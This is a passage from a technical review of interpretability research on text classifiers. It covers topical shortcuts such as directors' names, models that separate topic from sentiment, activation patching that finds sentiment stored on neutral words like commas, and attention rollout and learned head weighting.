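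Even a name can occasionally indicate sentiment. Joshi and colleagues mention the sentence "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", in which "Titanic" is the only clue to whether the review is positive or negative.

The distinction also determines how to test a classifier. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates invariance tests, in which the prediction should stay the same, from sensitivity tests, in which it should change. Replacing one director's name with another is an invariance test, while replacing "not" with "also" is a sensitivity test, as are the edits by Kaushik and colleagues.

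### A causal check from 2026

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK tests separately whether a pattern correlates with a label in the data and whether a classifier uses that pattern. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of certain words, as short pieces of code. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. To check whether a pattern has a causal effect on the classifier, a language model rewrites texts to remove it while preserving the correct label. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model confirms that the label still fits. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

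The check removes some strong correlations. In a natural language inference task, the pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the check for both BERT and RoBERTa. But this result comes from only 27 pairs of texts, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns each on SST-2 and IMDB, and had enough texts to test five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. BERT exploited none of the patterns tested. Removing a pattern lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

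This result shows that BERT does not depend on particular evaluative words when others can replace them, but not that sentiment classifiers are free of shortcuts. Nearly all the patterns consisted of evaluative words, such as "superb" and "excellent" or "stupid" and "crap", and none involved names or other topical words. The rewriting also had to preserve the sentiment, so a text that lost "superb" still had to express praise another way. Ravuru and Srivastava expected to find no exploited patterns, because sentiment words are how a text expresses its label. In their appendix, they go further and describe the patterns as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore", which the test cannot show.

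Their results for toxic comments are more like the example of the director's name. Six of the ten patterns included words for religious, racial or sexual groups, which describe the subject of a comment without being insults. Removing these patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, including insults like "idiot", so these figures are upper limits on the effect of the group words alone.

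## Models designed to hold topic and sentiment apart

The methods in the previous section test trained classifiers for topical shortcuts. Some researchers have instead changed the classifier itself. Ordinary attention gives each word a single weight, so a high weight on a dentist's name could mean that the name supports the sentiment label or only that it identifies the topic. Separate weights for topic and sentiment might distinguish these two cases.

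### Shared topic vectors

The Topic-Dependent Attention Model (TDAM) of Pergola and colleagues adds a set of topic vectors to a network much like the Hierarchical Attention Network. All reviews share these vectors, which start out random. At each word, the model compares the vector h from its recurrent encoder with every topic vector eₖ:

u = tanh(W h), αₖ = exp(u · eₖ) / Σₘ exp(u · eₘ), q = Σₖ αₖ eₖ

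This softmax runs over topics rather than words. With two topics and dot products of 2 and 0 for "dentist", the word belongs 88% to one topic and 12% to the other. The mixture q feeds into the encoder's next step, so the topic of one word influences how the model encodes the next. An ordinary attention layer then combines the words into a sentence vector, and the same procedure combines the sentences into a document vector.

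TDAM predicts the review's sentiment from the document vector and, in one version, also predicts its domain, such as restaurants or health. No label assigns a word to a topic, but the topic vectors still depend on labels because training adjusts them to reduce errors in these predictions. Nothing in the loss keeps sentiment out of the topic vectors. Pergola and colleagues want topics that carry sentiment, such as praise for food, so TDAM combines topic and sentiment more than it separates them.

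When both networks were trained on sentiment labels alone, TDAM reached 84.2% accuracy on Yelp and 78.9% on Amazon, compared with 83.7% and 78.4% for the Hierarchical Attention Network (HAN). Adding domain labels raised TDAM's accuracy to 84.5% and 79.1% but did not help HAN. These gains are small, though larger than the typical variation between test runs.

Pergola and colleagues judged the topics by clustering words according to their mixtures q and measuring the clusters' coherence, as Talebpour and colleagues did for BERT. TDAM's clusters were clearly more coherent than the Hierarchical Attention Network's and about as coherent as those of a good topic model. Pergola and colleagues also clustered restaurant sentences that people had labelled by aspect and sentiment. With 50 clusters, 51% of TDAM's clusters had at least half their sentences sharing both labels, compared with 40% of the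 Hierarchical Attention Network's. This is evidence that TDAM represents topic and sentiment jointly, but it doesn't show that either can be extracted separately.

In one heat map, TDAM highlights "dentist" and the dentist's name, "Rebecca", along with "nicest" and "happy", while the older network mostly highlights sentiment words. Pergola and colleagues count this as an advantage, but highlighting her name could equally be a shortcut if Rebecca's patients mostly write good reviews. An erasure test would help to decide, but their evaluation doesn't include one.

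### A second attention layer trained without labels

Yan, He and Gui (2022), in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, come closer to a real separation. Their model, HINT, processes each sentence in two ways:

- A recurrent encoder with ordinary attention produces a context vector s, which the model uses to predict the review's label.
- A second set of attention weights combines the plain word vectors into a sentence vector. The model compresses this into a short list of topic probabilities z, then tries to rebuild the sentence vector from the list. The loss for this part measures how well the rebuilt vector r′ matches, so it needs no labels.

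HINT then measures the similarity of every pair of sentences by taking the dot product of their topic probabilities. A softmax turns these similarities into weights, and each sentence's context vector becomes a weighted mixture of all the context vectors in the review. The classifier receives the average of these mixtures. To explain a prediction, HINT reports each sentence's most probable topic and the sentiment the classifier assigns to that sentence alone. For one film review, the explanation shows complaints about the acting and script, praise for the soundtrack and a negative verdict overall.

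The topics have a limited influence on the predicted sentiment. Because topic probabilities add up to 1, the similarity of two sentences always lies between 0 and 1. After the softmax, a sentence on the same topic can have at most e (about 2.7) times the weight of an unrelated one. Removing the step that mixes sentences by topic similarity lowered accuracy on IMDB only from 89.11% to 89.00%.

The loss penalises the dot product of s and r′ to keep the two parts distinct. This pushes the vectors towards right angles, but vectors at right angles can still contain the same information. Suppose s is (1, 0) for praise and (−1, 0) for complaints, while r′ is (0, 1) for praise and (0, −1) for complaints. The two vectors are always at right angles, yet the sentiment can be read from either one. The labels could also influence the topics indirectly, since the model uses the topics to compute its prediction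 and the whole network trains on one combined loss.

HINT was more accurate than both plain attention networks in the comparison (in per cent):

| Model | IMDB | Yelp health reviews | Guardian news topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 87.56 | 97.30 | 93.97 |
| Hierarchical Attention Network | 87.92 | 97.70 | 94.34 |
| HINT | 89.11 | 98.42 | 95.38 |

The separation probably contributes little to this lead. Without the penalty on the dot product, HINT still reached 89.03% on IMDB.

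### What HINT's topics contain

Yan and colleagues also ran an erasure test. They ranked words by their weight in HINT's topics, removed the top ones and measured the loss of accuracy on IMDB. For comparison, they used VMASK, a classifier that learns to mask unimportant words:

| Words removed | Loss with VMASK's ranking | Loss with HINT's ranking | Some of the words in HINT's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
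| 20 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points | unwatchable, flawless, dramas |
| 40 | 2.8 points | 3.8 points | perfection, comedies, screenwriter |
| 60 | 2.3 points | 4.6 points | complaint, funeral, werewolf |

The examples are the most direct evidence about the separation of topic and sentiment, and they count against it. "Unwatchable" and "flawless" express sentiment, yet they rank among the top words in topics that are supposed to be independent of the label.

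Yan and colleagues suggest that removing words like "comedies" and "screenwriter" hurts accuracy because these words are linked to topics with an implicit sentiment. If so, the classifier may be using them as shortcuts. But each batch also contains evaluative words, so we cannot tell from this test which kind of word caused the loss. HINT's attention weights also do not explain its good result. When Yan and colleagues removed words according to either set of attention weights, the number of words removed predicted the loss of accuracy less well than with VMASK.

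Three computer science graduates also rated explanations of 100 predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. HINT scored 4.37 for helping them work out the correct label, compared with 4.13 for VMASK and 3.89 for the Hierarchical Attention Network. It also scored highest on "faithfulness", with 4.28 against 4.06 and 3.92. But the raters judged only whether the explanation pointed to the model's predicted label, so this score measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Agreement between the raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

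On IMDB, HINT scored higher than two topic models on one measure of topic coherence, but lower than the older of the two models on two other measures.

### Attention heads as topics

Liu, Greene and Dong (2022), in *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention*, use two layers of attention to classify news articles. In the first layer, each of many attention heads has its own softmax over the words and produces its own summary of the article. The second layer gives each head a weight and adds up the summaries, and a linear classifier predicts the news category. A word's total weight is therefore a sum over heads:

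total weight of word j = Σₖ βₖ αₖⱼ

αₖⱼ is the weight of the word in head k, and βₖ is the weight of the head. Suppose a film review had one head for the subject, with a weight of 0.2, and one for the verdict, with a weight of 0.8. If "film" gets 0.6 from the subject head and 0.05 from the verdict head, its total is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. An ordinary heat map would show only the 0.16. The two layers also show that three quarters of it came through the subject head.

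This works only if the heads divide the words in that way, and the bi-level model was not designed to separate sentiment. Its only training labels are news categories, which are themselves topics, so the heads get no direct supervision on what to attend to.

Liu and colleagues compared the model with transformers but not with a plain attention network. With ready-made word vectors, the model reached 79.75% accuracy on one news collection and 69.72% on another, while BERT reached 82.12% and 75.01%. Using vectors from DistilBERT raised the model's accuracy to 82.82% and 75.74%, the best results in the comparison. It also made the topics much harder to interpret, because each word's DistilBERT vector already contains information about the surrounding words.

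The researchers based their claim that the heads are topics on coherence scores and their own reading of the word lists. Coherence averaged 0.58 and 0.56 on the two collections. But coherence alone is a poor guide to whether a head has a clear subject, since a list containing "depositors", "horseshoes" and "mailboxes" scored 0.61, while a sensible one about schedules scored 0.38.

Liu and colleagues also penalised attention that spreads over many words, to make each head focus on fewer. On the first collection, a moderate penalty reduced the spread from the equivalent of about 24 equally weighted words to about 9, and accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.0%. With a penalty ten times as large, each head attended to practically one word per article, and accuracy fell to 72.9%.

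Shi, Zhang and colleagues had already tested a similar design on sentiment in *Concept-based Abstraction-Aggregation Network for Interpretable Document Classification* (2020). Their model places two layers of attention on top of BERT and penalises heads that attend to the same words. With ten heads, it reached 92.14% accuracy on IMDB, slightly below the 92.60% of BERT with a single attention layer. The words that received the most attention in reviews classified as positive included "excellent" and "superb", but also the digits 8, 7 and 9, because many reviewers state their rating in the text.

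Shi and colleagues show how the heads divide up words for news articles but not for film reviews, so it is unclear whether any head attends mainly to the topical words of reviews. In the news results, one head attended mainly to places, and "boston" ranked high for business news because many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. A developer can spot this shortcut more easily when place names are grouped together.

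### Pushing sentiment out of the topics

To keep sentiment out of its topics, a model needs a loss that penalises it there. *A Disentangled Adversarial Neural Topic Model for Separating Opinions from Plots* (Pergola, Gui and He, 2020) presents DIATOM, a topic model without attention that uses such a loss. DIATOM compresses a review's word counts into an opinion vector and a plot vector, then reconstructs the review's words from both. Training on the ratings makes the opinion vector predict sentiment. Another loss term pushes the sentiment predicted from the plot vector towards equal probabilities for all classes. DIATOM also learns what plots look like from separate plot summaries, because a plot can contain strongly negative words. For example, one very favourable review of *The Hobbit* mentions an "evil influence".

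For the evaluation, 15 annotators labelled about 18,000 sentences as positive, negative, plot or none of these. Pergola and colleagues gave each topic the most common label among the ten sentences most similar to it. The share of opinion topics was close to the share they had set in advance. This is encouraging, but the shares would also match if the model had put equal numbers of opinion and plot topics in the wrong group.

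DIATOM also provides two rare examples of how a model treats directors' names. In Amazon reviews, "Nolan" appears in a plot topic with "Gotham" and "Joker", and "Jackson" appears in one with "Gandalf" and "Frodo". The model therefore groups both names with the subject of the film, as it should. They could still affect the opinion vector, since DIATOM computes both vectors from all the words.

A more direct test would be to train a new classifier to predict the rating from the plot vector alone. If it did better than guessing, the plot vector would still contain sentiment. The loss restricts only the sentiment prediction made during training, so a new classifier might find information that the original one missed. DIATOM's main experiments do not include this test.

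### Training on many topics instead

A simpler approach is to leave topic and sentiment together but train on many topics, so that words tied to one topic are less useful to the classifier. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*, by Stab, Miller and Gurevych, tests this idea on a task other than sentiment classification. It uses 25,492 sentences on eight controversial topics, labelled by whether they give an argument for or against something. The classifiers were trained on seven topics and tested on the eighth.

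As described earlier, the words with the highest average attention included few topical ones. Many instead assign good or bad attributes, such as "fair" and "wrong". The training topics may not deserve all the credit, because the classifier also receives the name of the topic. It computes each word's weight from the word's vector x and the average vector u of the topic's name:

α = σ(uᵀ W x)

The logistic function σ keeps each weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights in a sentence add up to 1. For a sentence arguing that school uniforms restrict students' freedom, changing the given topic to nuclear energy lowered the weight of "students" from 0.092 to 0.058 and raised that of "the" from 0.045 to 0.104.

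On unseen topics, this classifier reached an average F1 score of 0.658, compared with 0.592 for a recurrent network without attention or information about the topic. Part of the gain came from an extra input, each word's similarity to the topic's name. Attention without this input reached 0.623, and the input without attention reached 0.626.

When Stab and colleagues added training sentences on the test topic, the classifiers found more of the arguments but also produced more false positives. They inferred from the errors that the classifiers rely more on topical words when such sentences are available, but they did not compare attention weights before and after. If they are right, the choice of training data can change which words matter even when the architecture stays the same.

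In *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021) found that training on varied topics did not stop BERT from relying on topic words. They trained it on the same collection, again leaving out one topic at a time, and used LIME to find the 20 most influential words for each unseen topic. For gun control, these included "guns", "criminals" and "background", but no words that typically signal an argument, such as "if" or "because". They report that 62.5% of the top words were topical, but their printed lists contain only 53 topical words out of 160, about a third. That is still far more than the 19 argument words.

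The two studies disagree partly because they rank words differently. Stab and colleagues averaged each word's attention over its occurrences across all topics, whereas Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues added up each word's influence within one topic, which favours words that are frequent in that topic. The studies also used different models and explanation methods.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also trained a model on only function words and a few common words shared by all topics. Its F1 score on the eight topics was 0.501, against 0.642 for the full model, but it did better than the full model on topics that were less closely related. Several of the eight topics overlap, so a shortcut like relying on the word "criminals" can help with both gun control and the death penalty and go unnoticed in the test. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) raised the same concern, asking whether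 current models learn a general concept of an argument.

In sentiment classification, varied training topics should help most with words whose sentiment changes with the topic. "Unpredictable" can be praise for a plot and a complaint about a car's steering, so a classifier trained on both kinds of review is less likely to give the word a fixed polarity. Varied topics should help less with a director's name, which occurs almost only in film reviews. Adding reviews of restaurants and toasters barely changes the name's label purity, so the classifier can still learn to treat "Spielberg" as praise.

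## Causal tracing in transformers: sentiment stored on neutral words

In a deep transformer, the position of "film" can hold information from other words, so attention to that position is not necessarily attention to the word itself. To find out what a position contains and whether the model uses it, researchers copy internal values from the model's run on one text into its run on another and record how the output changes.

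### What a position contains after the first layer

Each transformer layer adds information to the vector at every position, some of it from other positions. Suppose a two-layer classifier processes a classification token followed by "film" and "terrible". In the first layer, "film" gives 0.8 of its attention to "terrible" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.8 to "film" and 0.2 to "terrible". The vector at "film" now also contains information from "terrible", and the verdict may come from that information, even though a heat map of the second layer would suggest that the classifier relies mainly on a topic word.

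In BERT, information can move in both directions. GPT-type models, which predict the next word, attend only to earlier positions, so the vector at "film" can contain information about the words before it but not those after it.

How serious this problem is depends on whether trained models store sentiment at neutral words. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested this in GPT-2 small and two larger models of the same type, Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-2.8b.

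### A direction for sentiment

They first looked for a direction in the model's internal vector space that separates positive from negative sentiment. The simplest of their five methods averages the model's vectors for about 30 positive adjectives and subtracts the average for about 30 negative ones. The dot product of any vector with this direction is a signed number, similar to the polarity score in the simple classifier, but researchers can compute it at every position in every layer.

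In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods found similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The directions also tracked sentiment in ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the sentiment of the words with the most extreme values, and its judgments matched the sign of the value for 78% to 89% of the words, depending on the method.

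The value at a word can change from layer to layer. In "Don't doubt it", the position of "doubt" has a negative value in the first layers and a positive one later, after the model has processed the negation. With every method, the value flipped in at least 78% of 27 such examples.

### Copying values between matched texts

These results show that the models' vectors contain sentiment, but not that the models use it. To test this, Tigges and colleagues used activation patching, which has three steps:

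1. Run the model on a text such as "This movie was great" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a matched text of the same length, such as "This movie was terrible", but replace one internal value with the saved one. This could be the output of one attention head at one position.
3. Measure how far the output moves towards that of the first text.

The main measure of the output is the logit difference, the model's raw score for a positive next word minus its raw score for a negative one. Copying the vectors at all positions of a layer would reproduce the first text's output, so the method can locate information only if it copies selected parts.

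A narrower version, directional patching, replaces only the part of a vector that lies along the sentiment direction. For example, if that direction is the first of two dimensions, patching (3, 5) with (−2, 4) gives (−2, 5).

On 460 pairs of phrases from SST, directional patching in a single layer of Pythia-1.4b reversed the predicted sentiment in up to 53.5% of cases, using a method that chooses the direction for its effect on the output. Directions from the other four methods reversed the prediction in only 12% to 17% of cases, and a random direction did so in 0.6%. The sentiment direction therefore affects predictions on real reviews, but a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives captures only part of what the model uses.

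### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues then traced which attention heads GPT-2 small uses to complete texts like "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". They patched one head at a time, kept those with a clear effect on the output, and worked backwards to the earlier heads that supplied them with information. They found a circuit, meaning a small part of the network that does most of the work on a task. It consists of nine heads, numbered here by layer and then by head, with both counts starting at 0:

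| Heads | Attend from | Attend mainly to |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | the second "movie" | the adjective and the verb |
| 8.5, 9.10 | the last word | the second "movie" |
| 9.2 | the last word | the adjective, the verb and the second "movie" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | the last word | the adjective and the verb |

The three heads in the first row add the sentiment of "horrible" and "hated" to the vector at "movie". Heads 8.5, 9.10 and 9.2 then carry it from there to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The other three heads take the sentiment directly from "horrible" and "hated". Tigges and colleagues call the storage at "movie" summarization, and compare it to what BERT does at its classification token. GPT-2 has no such token, but it uses an ordinary word in a similar way.

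Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb reversed the prediction in 97% of cases and lowered the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the sentiment direction at those words reversed the prediction in 58.3% of cases and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%, so this direction accounts for most of the circuit's effect.

In this short text, the sentiment information that passes through "movie" has a real but small effect on the output. Patching head 7.1 along the paths through 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7%, and patching 7.5 shifted it by 4%. Still, a heat map of head 8.5 would highlight "movie", and a reader could not tell from it that the vector at that position contains the sentiment.

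### Commas, names and distance

Sentiment stored on neutral words matters more in a harder task. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories about two people, one who hates parties and one who loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous", so it must connect each attitude with the right person.

Several important heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and carried information from there to the second "John" and to "feels". Later heads carried it from these two words to the end of the text. A person's name therefore held sentiment from elsewhere in the story. The name does not predict sentiment by itself, because the stories pair every name with both attitudes.

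To measure how much the commas contribute, the researchers froze the attention weights, so the model could not avoid the altered positions, and patched the value vectors:

| Positions patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| The phrase without the comma | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The commas had about as much effect as all the words before them.

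In another version of the stories, the phrase about parties ended with a full stop, followed by irrelevant text about hats. The more irrelevant text there was, the more the model relied on the full stop. With no irrelevant text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. These stories all follow one template, but if the same happens in long reviews, heat maps should mislead more for long texts than for short ones.

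### Removing sentiment from film reviews

For a test on natural text, Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" to the end of SST reviews and let Pythia-2.8b continue. They kept only reviews that the model classified correctly and that contained at least one comma, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the sentiment direction from the vectors, either at every position or only at the commas, in every layer:

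| Removed | Accuracy | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | – |
| Sentiment direction at all positions | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |

Removing random directions at all positions changed either measure by less than 1%, so the damage is specific to sentiment.

In the paper's summary, Tigges and colleagues report these results as losses of 76% and 36%, which are shares of the accuracy above chance. Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so the model had 50 percentage points to lose. Removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, or 76% of those 50, and removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36%. The 18 points are 47% of the 38, which is why Tigges and colleagues write that nearly half of the loss is due to commas.

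The "nearly half" figure also depends on the measure. By the logit difference, the commas account for 18 of 71 points, or about a quarter. The two measures can differ because accuracy changes only when a review's predicted label switches between positive and negative. Either share is large for a punctuation mark that expresses no opinion, especially since the researchers did not specifically select commas that follow an evaluative phrase.

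Replacing the whole vector at each comma with the average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points. Removing only the sentiment direction lowered it by almost the same amount, which suggests that little else at the commas matters for this task. But the experiment does not compare commas with an equal number of other neutral words, so it is unclear whether sentiment collects at commas in particular or spreads to most positions.

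### What attention on a neutral word can mean

A comma occurs about equally often in positive and negative reviews, yet the vector at its position can determine the predicted label. The distinction between label-relevant words and topic words therefore applies to the input words but not to positions in later layers. This makes any ranking of words by the classification token's last-layer attention less reliable.

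Storing sentiment on neutral words makes attention to a director's name even harder to interpret. If a transformer gives "Spielberg" high attention in a favourable review, the name may be a shortcut, or its position may hold the sentiment of "wonderful" from the same sentence. Tigges and colleagues did not study shortcut words, but two interventions could separate these explanations. One replaces the name in the text with that of an unknown director. The other keeps the text but replaces the late-layer vector at the name's position with the corresponding vector from a matched unfavourable review that contains the same name.

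| What the attention reflects | Effect of a new name | Effect of patching the position |
|---|---|---|
| The name is a shortcut | The prediction changes | Little change |
| The position stores sentiment from other words | Little change | The prediction changes |

If both change the prediction, both explanations are partly true. If neither does, the conclusion is less certain, because the model may store the same information at several positions.

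### Separators, first tokens and the size of a vector

Attention can also go to positions that contribute almost nothing. In BERT, much of it goes to commas, full stops, the classification token at the start of the text and the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Tang and colleagues found that sink tokens attract attention in a similar way in newer language models.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explain how a large weight can have a small effect. An attention head does not add up the vectors x at the positions it attends to. It first transforms each of them into a new vector f(x), using its value matrix and an output matrix, and then adds up the results:

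output = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

If f(xⱼ) is very short, position j contributes little however large its weight αⱼ is. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of the whole product, αⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖. With invented numbers, this can reverse the order of the words:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| film | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
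| terrible | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.40 |

They applied this measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The special tokens and punctuation had very large weights, but their contributions were generally small. For separators, the weight and the length of the transformed vector had a correlation of −0.69, so the two tended to cancel out. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for all other tokens.

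These results support a suggestion in *What Does BERT Look At?* that attending to the separator is a way of doing nothing. The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when the text contains nothing relevant to that head. In that case, the head can put the weight on a token with a very short transformed vector, which adds little to the output. The same explanation is plausible for sink tokens in newer models, but Kobayashi and colleagues tested only BERT and a translation model.

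BERT also tended to give shorter transformed vectors to words that were more frequent in its training data (frequency rank and length had a correlation of 0.75), while its attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency. Weighting attention by vector length should therefore make words like "the" appear less important. It doesn't obviously help with shortcut words, because a director's name is rare and, like "superb", may have a long vector.

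Kobayashi and colleagues found that commas contribute little, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that commas carry a large part of the sentiment. These results are compatible because the first is an average over all heads of a BERT not trained on sentiment, and the second comes from a different model on sentiment tasks. Tigges and colleagues also weighted attention by vector length when they analyzed the party stories, and the comma still stood out. Assuming that all punctuation in a heat map is noise and deleting it would therefore be a mistake.

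A vector's length has no sign and does not depend on its direction. A long vector at right angles to the sentiment direction does not affect sentiment, while a fairly short one along it may decide the label. The dot product of αⱼf(xⱼ) with the sentiment direction, the counterpart of weight times polarity in the simple classifier, would address both problems for a single head.

### Following attention through the layers

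Measuring vector lengths corrects the weights within one layer but does not trace information back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways of doing this, attention rollout and attention flow. Rollout first averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer. Because each layer adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, rollout then mixes the averaged weights A equally with the identity matrix I, in which every position attends only to itself:

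Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices from the first layer to the last gives each input word's share in the final vector. In the two-layer example above, half of the classification token's final vector comes from its own earlier vector. The shares of the two words are

film: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

terrible: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.26

The last layer alone gave 0.8 to "film" and 0.2 to "terrible", so rollout recovers much of the influence that passed through "film". But the result depends heavily on the equal mix. Without the identity matrix, as in the layer-wise attention tracing of Wu and colleagues, the shares would be 0.16 for "film" and 0.84 for "terrible". A layer may not mix old and new information equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as an approximation of how the internal vectors change.

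Attention flow, the pipe-like calculation that Brandl and colleagues compared with readers' gaze, uses the same matrices as rollout but takes much more computation. For a text of n tokens, the work grows with n⁴ for flow and n² for rollout, so doubling the length of a review multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a method that alters attention and measures the effect on the output, rules out attention flow for large language models for this reason.

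Both methods use only attention weights, so they also lack a sign. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout does not depend on which class has the highest score. *AtMan* tested rollout on a question-answering dataset, where rollout's average precision in finding the relevant text was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. Rollout was designed for classifiers, but this test adapted it to a model that generates text, so the gap may be smaller for a BERT sentiment classifier.

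### Learning how far to trust each head

Averaging over heads gives a head that finds evaluative words the same influence as one that attends to separators. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a coefficient θₕ for every head in the model. The importance of word j is then

importance of word j = Σₕ θₕ αₕⱼ

Here αₕⱼ is the attention that head h gives to word j while the model generates its answer. Suppose one head gives 0.4 to "terrible" and 0.1 to "film", and another gives 0.1 to "terrible" and 0.6 to "film". Their plain average ranks "film" first, with 0.35 against 0.25. If erasure tests show that only the first head's weights reliably indicate which words affect the prediction, its coefficient might be 1 and the other's 0. "Terrible" then ranks first, with 0.4 against 0.1.

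To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use 2,000 training examples. For each one, they hide random halves of the input from the model 32 times and record how the probability of its answer changes. They then choose the coefficients so that the importance of the visible words best predicts these changes. This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but they only have to do it once per model. Explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

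The resulting method, AT2, consistently beat average attention and a gradient method at predicting the effect of hiding parts of the input. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear formula to each text, as LIME does, using dozens of erasures or more per text. Its advantage over average attention was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model for which average attention worked poorly. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself.

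This is good evidence that attention weights contain usable information about importance, provided that erasure tests determine how to combine them. But the tasks were answering questions, summarising and reasoning, so the results may not carry over to sentiment. AT2 also uses only the attention from the answer to the input. If "terrible" affects the answer mainly through a comma, the direct attention on "terrible" may be too low to reveal its effect. And because each head has one coefficient for all words, a head that attends equally to "superb" and "terrible" gives both the same sign, even when one of them counts against the answer.

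### Sentiment circuits in newer work

Recent activation-patching studies agree that the location of sentiment in a transformer changes from layer to layer, but they disagree about the details. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) used thousands of artificial sentence pairs. In the first four layers, patching had the strongest effect at the sentiment word, and the effect hardly depended on the rest of the sentence. In later layers, the effect varied much more with context. This supports the idea that a position's link to its own word weakens with depth.

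Hatua also concludes that GPT-2 processes negation, sarcasm and other effects of context mainly in the last four layers, but this conclusion is less secure. Hatua reports that the last three layers were the most important for 13 of 15 kinds of context, but also that 7 kinds had their strongest effect in the first three layers. These claims cannot both be true. Late layers also contain the nearly finished result, so patching them can change the output even if the model combined the words in earlier layers.

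Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, studied Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each test compared good, bad and neutral messages on the same topic, such as news of acceptance to a PhD programme, news of rejection, and a neutral message about the programme. In 69% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, good news made the model's next word more positive than the neutral message did and bad news made it more negative. The topic alone therefore cannot explain the responses, but the models may simply have been reacting to words such as "accepted" and "rejected".

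Venkatesh's main claim is that bad news has its strongest effect at 14% to 27% of the models' depth and good news at 53% to 66%. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the positivity score. Patching in values from bad news should lower this score, so if "maximum" means the largest increase rather than the largest change in either direction, the early peak for bad news could mark the layers where patching had the least effect.

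A single sentiment direction also seems to describe newer models incompletely. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write positive and negative versions of 221 events, varying the tone and intended audience. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between the representations of positive and negative texts pointed in nearly the same direction for new events as for the training events (cosine similarity of at least 0.95). But for a typical individual pair, this direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

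Part of the remainder reflected tone and audience. When Du and colleagues adjusted Llama's internal vectors along the tone part, judges preferred the result for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of outputs. Removing one direction from a comma's vector, as Tigges and colleagues did, may therefore leave other information about how the text expresses its opinion.

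Finding such information does not prove that a model uses it, as *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) also notes. That paper tests what information the vectors contain and intervenes to add or remove that information. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces circuits for a related task, expressing emotion in generated text, and uses them to control which emotion a model expresses.

Sentiment can also arise without any evaluative word. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested language models on descriptions such as a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn in the missing person's place. The models detected almost without error that such scenes were emotionally significant, and patching confirmed that the internal signal affected their output. "Plate" and "urn" are topic words, but here they are the evidence of sentiment, and replacing either could change what the passage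 conveys. High attention on them would not indicate a shortcut or sentiment stored there from other words.
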